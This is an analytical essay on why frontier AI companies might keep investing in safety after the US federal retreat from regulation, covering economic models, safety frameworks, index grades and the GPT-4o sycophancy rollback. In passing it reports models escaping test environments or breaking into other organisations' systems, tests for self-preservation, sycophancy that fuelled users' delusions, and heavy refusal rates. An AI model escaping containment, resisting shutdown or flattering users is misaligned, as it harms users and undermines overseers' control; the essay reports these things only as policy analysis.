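# Why AI companies might keep investing in safety without a threat of regulation

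## The threat of regulation and the rival explanations

A frontier AI company builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. All of them spend something on keeping their models from doing serious harm. They pay people to check whether a model would help someone build a weapon or break into a network, train the model to refuse, publish reports on what they found, and occasionally hold back a product. No US federal statute requires most of this.

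A common explanation for why AI companies invest in safety is that they restrain themselves a little to avoid stricter regulation. If that were their only reason, they should invest less once the threat of binding rules recedes. The US federal government has turned away from binding rules on frontier AI since January 2025 (the "federal retreat" below), so the prediction can now be checked against what the companies have done.

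Safety effort is the money and staff a company commits, and the delays and lost sales it accepts, to lower the chance that its models cause serious harm. Delaying a release by two months for more testing counts, but a speech about safety doesn't, because the company gives up almost nothing to make it. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe what a company gives up when it develops AI carefully. It pays for testing and research, may lose the advantage of being first to market, may have to sell a product that performs worse (their example is a speed limit on self-driving cars), and forgoes revenue from systems it decides not to build. They thought a company might never recover these costs through sales and avoided lawsuits.

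Some of this effort is visible to outsiders, such as the system card a company publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Internal testing and monitoring are mostly hidden. The difference matters because people can credit a company only for the effort they can see. What happens inside a company can become public, though. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts that on the day in September 2026 when OpenAI signed a public safety pledge at the White House, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before.

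### How a threat produces restraint

Regulatory threat means a company's expectation that government will impose or tighten binding rules if voluntary conduct disappoints. Three economists, John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, worked out how such a threat could produce restraint in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Their case was pollution, and in its simplest form the story has three steps:

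1. The firms in an industry choose how much to clean up voluntarily.
2. The people who suffer from the pollution look at the result and decide whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning is expensive, since they have to inform themselves, find each other and pay for lobbying.
3. If they campaign, both sides lobby and the government sets a mandatory standard. If they stay home, the voluntary level stands.

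The firms can see the later steps coming. Suppose, with numbers made up for illustration, that the law people could expect to win is worth 100 to them compared with no clean-up, and that the campaign would cost them 60. If the firms do nothing, people campaign and come out 40 ahead. If the firms clean up by an amount worth 40, a law would add only another 60, which is exactly what the campaign costs, and nobody has a reason to start one. So the firms stop at 40. In symbols, they choose the smallest voluntary restraint *v* for which

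B(L) − B(v) ≤ C

where B is the public's benefit from a given level of restraint, L is the law it could expect to win and C is the cost of campaigning. Since *v* is laxer than L, the firms prefer it to the law, and they save the expense of lobbying as well.

Voluntary restraint therefore always falls short of the law it averts, and the difference is worth as much to the public as campaigning for the law would have cost it. If campaigning costs more than the law is worth, the firms do nothing, because they face no threat of regulation. Maxwell and colleagues gave conditions under which voluntary restraint benefits both the firms and the public, because neither has to pay for the political fight.

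For AI, a White House hostile to new rules makes a campaign longer, which raises C, and reduces what the campaign is likely to win, which lowers L. Both changes reduce *v*, so the explanation predicts less effort after the federal retreat. The explanation works best where an industry can act together, because averting a law benefits every company, including those that did nothing to help. Each company therefore has some reason to leave the work to the others.

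Maxwell and colleagues looked for evidence in toxic chemicals, whose release American plants have had to report publicly since the late 1980s. They compared US states between 1988 and 1992, using membership in conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found that releases fell faster where membership was higher. This fits the theory, but the proxy is a loose one. A state with more conservationists also has more shoppers who would boycott a polluter, more neighbours who would sue it and more employees who would be ashamed to work there, so several other motives would explain the pattern about as well.

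The claim that voluntary action reduces demand for a law has more direct support. Malhotra (2019) described experiments, run with Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz, on environmental activists, political officials and ordinary citizens. Participants said how much they supported a strict measure, such as a government ban on plastic food packaging, before and after reading about companies regulating themselves. The companies' change was either serious (containers with 70% recycled content) or weak (30%), and either all companies or only half took part. In the researchers' simulations, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when the industry did nothing, 16% when every company made the weak change, and 4% when every company made the serious one.

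So the feeble version bought the industry about four fifths of the protection that the serious one did, provided everyone joined. A group of companies that cared only about avoiding a law would get everyone to promise something modest in public and would see little point in going deeper. Hidden effort would be worth even less to it, except where it prevents the sort of accident that gets laws passed. (Plastic packaging is a long way from frontier AI, and people may judge half-measures more harshly when the harm in question is a catastrophe.)

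In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied whether companies keep promises to regulate themselves. They looked at American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

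A stronger threat of regulation may therefore not produce more restraint. A direct threat may lead a company to sign a commitment even if it doesn't intend to change much, while routine inspection seems to help willing companies keep their commitments. Short and Toffel's evidence suggests that losing inspectors would be a greater concern after a federal retreat than losing the threat of regulation.

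### The federal threat from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, accepted eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and publish a report with each significant release. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the White House's text of the commitments, put the threat of regulation in writing. It describes the pledges as "only a first step" towards binding obligations and states that the companies intend them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. In October 2023 President Biden followed the commitments with an executive order that, as NOTUS noted, included mandatory information-sharing with the federal government.

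President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order setting up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. These moves matter as much to the regulatory-threat explanation as the revocation does, because a company that no longer worried about federal regulation could still worry about state laws, such as California's.

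US policy wavered in 2026. On June 2 Trump signed an order on AI oversight, less than two weeks after postponing the ceremony for a similar one, as O'Brien reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). The new order lets the government vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before their release. PPC Land described it as a revival of the safety review that Trump had abolished 17 months earlier, and a spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told NOTUS that the change of tone was immense. However, the review is no longer mandatory, since according to Newsday it happens only if the developer agrees to take part.

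Then, on September 29, 2026, came the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. (It also goes by the name White House Accord on Super Intelligence; as Hiscott and Hendrycks explained in *AISN #83* (2026), "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred term for AI.) OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, after several of them had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments or into other organisations' systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers:

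- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

The Joint Commitment has no penalty for noncompliance. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It also had no dates until early December, when the companies agreed on those Stan listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for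 technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for a first compliance review by the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

An industry that wanted the most protection while committing to as little as possible would probably produce an agreement much like this one. All the leading companies signed it, in front of cameras, and its content is modest. But it is hard to say what law they would have been averting. The White House behind the 2023 pledges announced that legislation would follow, while the one behind the 2026 pledges opposes legislation, and Congress is, on Duball's account, at an impasse. The signatories did accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and both Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the agreement a start. They may have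 been thinking of a later Congress or president, or they may have had other reasons to want to be publicly associated with safety after months of stories about models hacking strangers.

The federal retreat is an imperfect test of what companies do without a threat of regulation. The European Union's AI Act stayed in place throughout, and US states kept legislating, including California, which passed a transparency law specifically for frontier AI. Federal pressure also partly returned in 2026.

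### Five other motives

The five rivals to the regulatory-threat explanation are these:

- **Reputational risk.** A company avoids harm because a public disaster would cost it users, investors and goodwill.
- **Lawsuits and liability.** It avoids harm because injured people can sue, and courts can make it pay.
- **Business customers.** It makes its models safer because the firms that buy them won't build on something that leaks data or runs amok.
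- **Keeping researchers.** It invests in safety because scarce staff, who could work anywhere, prefer an employer that takes the danger seriously.
- **Leaders' own beliefs.** The people in charge think their models could cause a catastrophe and don't want to cause one.

Most of these appear in some form in the 2019 paper by Askell and colleagues, all of whom then worked at OpenAI. They argued that in most industries, incentives to make safe products come from the market, liability law and regulation, and that all three are weaker for AI companies.

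The market rewards safety only if buyers can tell safe products from unsafe ones. Airline passengers can't evaluate aviation software, and AI buyers have the same difficulty with neural networks whose decisions even their developers struggle to explain. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor plan when a failure might be irreversible. A major AI disaster would also hurt large numbers of people who were never the company's customers and so can't punish it by leaving.

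Liability is supposed to fill that gap. Askell and colleagues doubted that it would, partly because some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are too diffuse to pin on one company, and partly because others are too big. A company can't lose more than it has. If a hypothetical company worth $100 billion had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage would be $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss would be at most $1 billion. The company's share of the expected damage shrinks as the possible catastrophe grows, so liability is weakest as a motive for reducing catastrophic risk (the risk of mass deaths or loss of human control over AI).

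Competition makes all this worse. If coming first is worth much more than coming second, a company that cuts its testing gets ahead, its rivals cut theirs to catch up, and they all end up in roughly the same position with more dangerous products. Drug companies also race to be first, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability and the market, which in older industries have made firms bear more of the cost of their failures. Their argument assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, and they conceded that latecomers often do better, which would reduce the pressure to cut corners.

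Askell and colleagues say less about staff and leaders. Research talent is among the scarce resources that a company can grab by moving early, so the need for researchers can push towards speed as well as caution. They think motives other than profit, such as not wanting to hurt people, rarely push against careful development. "Rarely" may be too strong, because a leader who is frightened of AI and even more frightened of a careless rival has a reason to hurry. They nonetheless analysed companies as if only profit mattered, as a worst case. They said they didn't believe this and that treating companies this way could become self-fulfilling.

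If they were right, the commercial motives alone should lead companies to put some effort into safety, but less than the public would want, and the shortfall should be largest for the biggest risks. This prediction came from theory in 2019, before any of these companies had a mass-market chatbot, and what the companies have done since can be evidence against it.

### Inferring a motive from conduct

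Companies' explanations of their own motives are some evidence, but a company has an interest in which explanation people believe. Its conduct is better evidence, though a single act usually fits several motives.

The 2023 commitments, for example, list three reasons for red-teaming: it helps to build successful products, keeps up public confidence and guards against national security threats. A company could accept those reasons out of concern for sales, reputation or safety. The promise to protect model weights is even more ambiguous. Stolen weights could end up with terrorists, but the document also describes them as "core intellectual property", which a company with no interest in safety would still protect.

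What helps is discriminating evidence, meaning conduct that one motive predicts and another does not. The logic is ordinary probability:

new odds of A over B = old odds × P(conduct | A) ÷ P(conduct | B)

Suppose a company would publish a system card 90% of the time if it feared regulation, and also 90% of the time if its leaders feared a catastrophe. The ratio of these probabilities is one, so a system card doesn't help us tell which fear motivates the company. Now suppose it would spend two months on unannounced tests 5% of the time if it feared regulation and 30% of the time if its leaders feared a catastrophe. Learning that it ran those tests multiplies the odds in favour of fear of catastrophe by six. Nobody has real numbers of this kind for AI companies, but it is worth asking about every episode whether the ratio is far from one.

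The motives differ in who has to notice the effort and in what should make it rise or fall:

| Motive | Who has to notice | What should move the effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulatory threat | Legislators, officials, campaigners | The odds of a binding rule |
| Reputational risk | The public, the press, investors | Scandals and press attention |
| Lawsuits and liability | Judges, juries, insurers | New suits, verdicts and statutes |
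| Business customers | The buyers' security and legal staff | The share of revenue that comes from firms |
| Keeping researchers | Current and prospective staff | Competition for researchers |
| Leaders' own beliefs | Nobody | New evidence about the danger |

The most obvious thing to check is timing. If safety effort drops soon after the threat of regulation does, and nothing else has changed, the threat was probably one reason for the effort. Steady effort is harder to interpret, because companies hire and plan years ahead and may expect the next administration to be stricter than this one. And if the threat and another motive were each enough to sustain the effort, removing the threat would change nothing, even if it had been a real motive.

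*Differences between companies* help separate the explanations because the federal retreat from regulation reached every company at the same time. If one company then cut back on safety and another didn't, the reason must be something that differs between them, such as their customers or leaders. But there are only about half a dozen companies to compare, and these traits occur together. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, attracts researchers who worry about AI and has leaders who say they do too, so its conduct alone isn't enough to separate the effects of the three.

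The *visible against hidden effort* comparison separates motives that need an audience from the one that doesn't, but less cleanly than the table suggests. Researchers see much of what the public can't, so a company that wants to keep them might invest heavily in internal work. Lawyers can obtain internal documents in a lawsuit, which gives a company a reason to run tests and possibly a reason to write less down. A company that fears the legal or political consequences of an accident also has a reason to do hidden testing that prevents one. The evidence is also limited, because outsiders mostly learn of hidden effort when the company decides to tell them.

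*Willingness to bear a cost* is the hardest to fake. A company might publish a blog post for almost any motive, but far fewer motives would lead it to cancel a product. If it gives up more than it could plausibly gain, or avoid losing, through the reactions of legislators, courts, customers or recruits, its leaders' own beliefs become the most likely remaining explanation. Even then, the leaders may have acted because they overestimated the benefit to the company.

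## What companies did after the federal retreat of 2025

When Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, the voluntary commitments of 2023 stayed in place. The companies' compliance with them just before the retreat is therefore a useful baseline.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models. They scored all 16 companies that had signed by 2024. A company got a point only if its own published documents showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors. The team stopped collecting evidence on December 31, 2024, three weeks before the revocation.

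The average signatory could document only about half of what it had promised (53%), even under an administration that had announced binding rules. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Meta and Amazon each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. xAI never signed the commitments.

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps its marketing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports average 17%.) A zero may reflect secrecy, since companies have decent reasons not to publish how they guard their weights. Still, the record already had gaps in 2024, which the federal retreat of 2025 can't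 explain.

### What continued or grew

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, policies that specify which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Several, including Meta and (in draft) xAI, did so in February 2025, weeks after the revocation. OpenAI revised its framework in April, xAI finalised its own in August and Google DeepMind issued a new version in September. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), twelve companies had published frameworks by November, though implementation was mixed.

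During the same year, safety frameworks stopped being purely voluntary. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's frontier AI transparency law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. A framework from February 2025 is therefore better evidence of what a company does voluntarily than one from the end of the year, though companies that published in February were keeping a promise they had made before the retreat.

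Outside testing also continued. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws on two years of frontier model testing that began in November 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had partnerships with outside testers in 2026. These tests are not fully independent, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay some testers. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing of its flagship model finished only after the model was already in broad use inside the company.

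In the most unusual piece of outside testing, two rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models in the summer of 2025. Both published the results in late August. Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models would help with misuse, flatter deluded users or try to preserve themselves. It found that o3, a reasoning model, behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, such as planning an attack. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did well at putting a developer's instructions above a user's, but were somewhat worse than o3 at resisting prompts designed to get round their safeguards. When tested on whether they invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, which kept their errors down but made them somewhat less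 useful.

The exchange took staff time, and each company let a competitor publicise its models' faults. But it delayed no releases, because all the models were already on sale, and it didn't oblige either company to repeat it.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for a new model. Companies were slower to publish their whistleblowing policies. By July 2025 only OpenAI had published its full policy, after the press reported that it had used restrictive non-disparagement clauses. By June 2026 Anthropic had also published its full policy, and Meta and Google DeepMind had disclosed some details of theirs.

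### The lapses of spring 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on March 25, 2025, without a safety report. It published a short model card about three weeks later. Google defended this by saying the release was experimental, but people were using the model in the meantime, and a report published after a release can't help anyone decide whether the release is wise.

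On April 14 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card at all, on the grounds that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That may well have been within the letter of its promises. As Wang and colleagues note, the July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time, and GPT-4.1 wasn't even OpenAI's most capable model. But it was one of the two OpenAI models that Anthropic later found readiest to help with misuse, so a model can fall outside the definition and still be worth a report. (xAI released Grok 4 that July without a model card, and Grok 4 was its flagship.)

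The day after GPT-4.1 came out, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with "each frontier model release". The promise appears in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced a new version of its safety framework. The framework itself, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is about severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two thresholds:

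- **High.** The model could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, for example by helping a novice create a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model.
- **Critical.** The model could open up routes to severe harm that have no precedent. OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it, and must halt development until it has worked out what adequate ones would be.

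An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice.

Under a clause added in the new version, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

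Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause within a day. The conditions do constrain OpenAI, especially the public acknowledgement, which would be embarrassing. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the others, and being more protective than the least careful company in the field isn't a demanding standard. Anthropic said in its May 2025 policy that it too might lower its required safeguards in similar circumstances, and that it would then press the US government to regulate.

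Around the same time, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had considerably shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. If the reports were right, the shorter reviews may matter more than a missing system card, because the card only describes the safety work done in the review.

### What the frameworks promise

The twelve frameworks are less impressive when read than their number suggests. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded them against 65 criteria based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. Their criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing it, and governing the process. A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework never mentions the matter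 and 100% if it covers it to the highest possible standard, with firm commitments ("we will") scoring higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Meta got 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

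These scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. It is fairer to compare each company with the best that AI companies already do. A company that copied the best existing provision on each of the 65 criteria would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the best provisions add up to 75% and the median is 20%. Board risk committees and internal auditors are well established, so companies could adopt them without waiting for any research. The median is only 6% for plans to keep control of a model that acts against its developers, and there companies may not know what to promise.

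Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. In several places the new wording was weaker:

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | Commits to having outsiders test its safeguards | Says it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | Would notify law enforcement immediately | "May notify" law enforcement |
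| Google DeepMind | One threshold is AI research speeding up substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate | The same threshold refers only to "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Names the internal councils that review decisions | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | Doesn't mention competitors' risk as a reason to deploy | Lets a small increase in risk relative to competitors count in favour of deployment |

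Google DeepMind's new version was vaguer than the old one, but it also covered more dangers, including manipulation and misaligned models. Neither company gave much explanation, so it is hard to tell whether they had learned that an old threshold was badly chosen or had just found it inconvenient. Anthropic did explain itself at length when it dropped its unilateral pause pledge in February 2026. That change came too late to affect the scores, so Anthropic's first place is based on a policy it has since replaced.

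### Grades over three editions

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, runs the broadest of these assessments. It gathers evidence on each company and gives it to a panel of outside experts, who grade the company from A+ to F in six domains. The overall grade is the average of the six. The first edition appeared in November 2024. Three have followed since the federal retreat began: the *AI Safety Index* (July 2025), the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026).

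| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Evidence up to | June 24, 2025 | November 8, 2025 | June 3, 2026 |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
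| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

I don't think OpenAI's fall from C+ to C is meaningful, since its score dropped by only 0.03 points. Differences of about a tenth of a point are probably noise, because the panel changed between editions, reviewers weighted the indicators as they liked, and the 2026 edition added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

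The larger changes in score are harder to dismiss. Over a year, xAI's score roughly halved and Meta's rose by a quarter, while Anthropic's barely changed. The federal retreat alone can't explain why the scores moved in different directions.

The domain grades for Summer 2026 show where the leaders earn their marks:

| | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
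| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

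The top three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all get their best or equal best grades for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, which covers plans and research for keeping very advanced AI under control. Their existential safety grades improved slightly in the year from July 2025, from D to D+ for Anthropic, F to D+ for OpenAI and D- to D for Google DeepMind.

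The index's risk assessment grade probably best reflects the safety work companies actually did, because it is based on the tests they ran, not the tests they said they would run. Anthropic and OpenAI each fell from B on this measure in the winter edition to C+ in the next. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received praise for the only trials in which human participants used a model to test how far it could help someone build a biological weapon. According to the edition a year later, none of the nine companies had run trials of this kind on the flagship models assessed. This expensive practice seems to have lapsed, although a company might have run such trials on a different model.

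Some companies' grades for safety frameworks rose, however. Anthropic went from C+ to B- and Meta from D+ to C-, in the same edition that criticised both, along with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for weakening their pause pledges. A grade can rise even when a framework loses its most demanding promise, because the grade also reflects any detail the framework gains.

### Mistral's last place

Mistral came last of the nine companies in the index, even though it is French and the European Union has the most extensive AI law of any place where these companies are based, except perhaps China. It had promised a safety framework at Seoul but, as Stelling and colleagues noted, hadn't published one. It also didn't answer the index's survey and did badly on safety benchmarks, and reviewers found its leaders dismissive of frontier risks.

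The case offers some support for the idea that having a strict regulator nearby doesn't make a company careful, but it is weak evidence that regulation doesn't work.

The AI Act applies to any company that sells in the EU, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so Mistral's European headquarters don't expose it to much more EU regulation than they face. The Commission also couldn't enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, two months after the index stopped collecting evidence. And a company could in principle satisfy the regulator by giving its framework to the AI Office without publishing it, and still get an F from a panel that reads public documents.

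Mistral is also an awkward comparison because the index includes at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, so a company can be included even if its models are less capable than the leaders'. Less capable models need less testing, at least for catastrophic risks. A better comparison would be Mistral's own conduct before and after the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

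### What the measures miss

All three assessments mostly measure documents. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves, and Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks. A company that does careful safety work but publishes little about it would score badly on both, and a company that publishes well-written commitments it doesn't intend to keep would score well. The choice of sources can also change the ranking. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas the index puts Google DeepMind well ahead because it also uses research, benchmark results, press reports and survey answers.

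That makes the index the best of the three on actual conduct, but the Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't verify what companies tell it and must assume their official reports are truthful. The survey is also voluntary. Five of the nine companies answered it in 2026, and xAI failed to respond for the first time.

The institute is also an advocate on AI risk, and its president, Max Tegmark, responded to the July 2025 grades by calling legally binding standards the only solution. The panel is independent, but the institute chose its members and the indicators. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement against developing superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. Another is how the company engages with proposed safety laws. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy, regardless of its safety testing. I expect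 this to lower all the grades somewhat, especially for companies that lobby against regulation. It is less likely to explain xAI's decline, which has more to do with limited testing and reports that its chatbot had produced sexual images of minors.

The biggest gap in the three assessments is that none has a figure for what any company spends on safety, because companies rarely disclose one. If a company had halved or doubled its safety budget in 2025 and kept publishing system cards, its scores might hardly have changed.

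### The pattern to explain

With those reservations, any account of the companies' motives has to fit three features of the record. Safety work continued after January 2025, but unevenly, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind well ahead of xAI throughout. Companies published more safety documents. But the companies that published the most weakened or added conditions to the promises that would cost the most to keep, such as holding back a model while a rival sells one.

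The timing of that last change leaves its cause unclear. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, with no safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Up to then, its promise to withhold dangerous models had barely constrained it. By the first half of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, companies had models that they themselves judged too consequential to release without robust restrictions. The promises became harder to keep during the same period that the federal government lost interest in enforcing anything like them, and either change could have led companies to weaken their promises.

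## Reputational risk

A company worried about its reputation avoids causing harm because it expects that users, investors or the public would trust it less and take their money elsewhere. Business customers and job applicants also care about a company's reputation, but they usually know more about the company than the public does and want more specific things from it.

Fear of reputational damage is distinct from fear of regulation, though the two are easy to confuse because many laws begin with a scandal. Companies themselves treat the two together. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring the industry "broad reputational damage", a public backlash and sweeping regulation, as Ortutay reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). The distinction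 matters when users and legislators react differently. The federal retreat in January 2025 made it less likely that a scandal would lead to a law, but it didn't make users more forgiving, so a company that was careful only for the sake of its reputation had no reason to change course.

For reputation to make a company careful, four things have to be true:

1. Outsiders can see the lapse.
2. They can tell which company was responsible.
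3. They act on what they know, for example by cancelling a subscription or refusing to invest.
4. The company loses more this way than the safety work would have cost.

When a chatbot insults people, users post screenshots, so the failure meets the first two conditions within minutes. A chatbot's ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen may not meet even the first, because nobody outside the company knows about it until someone tries.

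### What a lapse costs

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, the economists Klein and Leffler (1981) asked why a firm would keep a promise about quality that no court will enforce. They assumed that the firm's managers want only to be rich and don't value honesty for its own sake.

Customers in the model can't check quality before they buy. A firm that cheats saves money once, then every customer hears about it and stops buying. The firm therefore stays honest only if the future profits it would lose are worth more than the one-time gain. If competition has pushed the price down to cost, the firm has no such profits to lose, so it will cheat even though every customer will find out.

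Klein and Leffler assumed that everyone learns of a lapse. With a chance of discovery added, a company keeps its standard if

S ≤ p × π ÷ r

where S is what it would save by a lapse, p is the chance that outsiders discover it, π is the yearly profit the company owes to being trusted, and r is its discount rate, the rate at which it marks down future money. Dividing the yearly profit by the discount rate gives the value today of a profit that would otherwise go on forever.

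Suppose that skipping a set of tests would save a company $100 million, that trust brings in $50 million a year and that the discount rate is 10%. Trust is then worth $500 million. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the company expects to lose $250 million by skipping the tests, so it runs them. If the chance is 10%, it expects to lose only $50 million, so it skips them. The company runs the tests as long as the chance of discovery is at least 20%.

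The formula also assumes that customers who discover a lapse never come back. If they forgive the company after a year, it loses about $50 million and will skip the tests even if it is sure to be caught. Klein and Leffler noted that cheating is more profitable when customers forget or when new ones haven't heard about it. A company that thinks the next two years will decide who wins the AI race might also discount future profits at 50% a year. Customers' trust is then worth only $100 million to it, and a 50% chance of discovery no longer deters it.

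The formula doesn't include the size of the harm. A worse disaster may be easier to discover and harder to forgive, but reputational loss is limited, as liability is, because a company can't lose more trust than it has.

A company that invests in safety to protect its reputation will probably put more into visible work than hidden work, repair the damage quickly after a scandal, and do little about harms that nobody will notice or trace to it.

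### The withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such repair in unusual detail. On April 25, 2025, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users complained widely, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model even supported delusions and destructive ideas.

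Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the model's old version, which took about a day. On Tuesday it published a first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it admitted "We fell short". The longer account followed that Friday.

The flattery was obvious to users and clearly OpenAI's doing. The company reversed it in four days, even though the US government was not threatening to regulate flattery, as the reputational explanation predicts. But the reversal was easy because the old version was still available, and a company that only wanted a better product would have done the same.

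Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the release process had no test for it. The standard tests looked good, and OpenAI went ahead because a small group of users who tried the update liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

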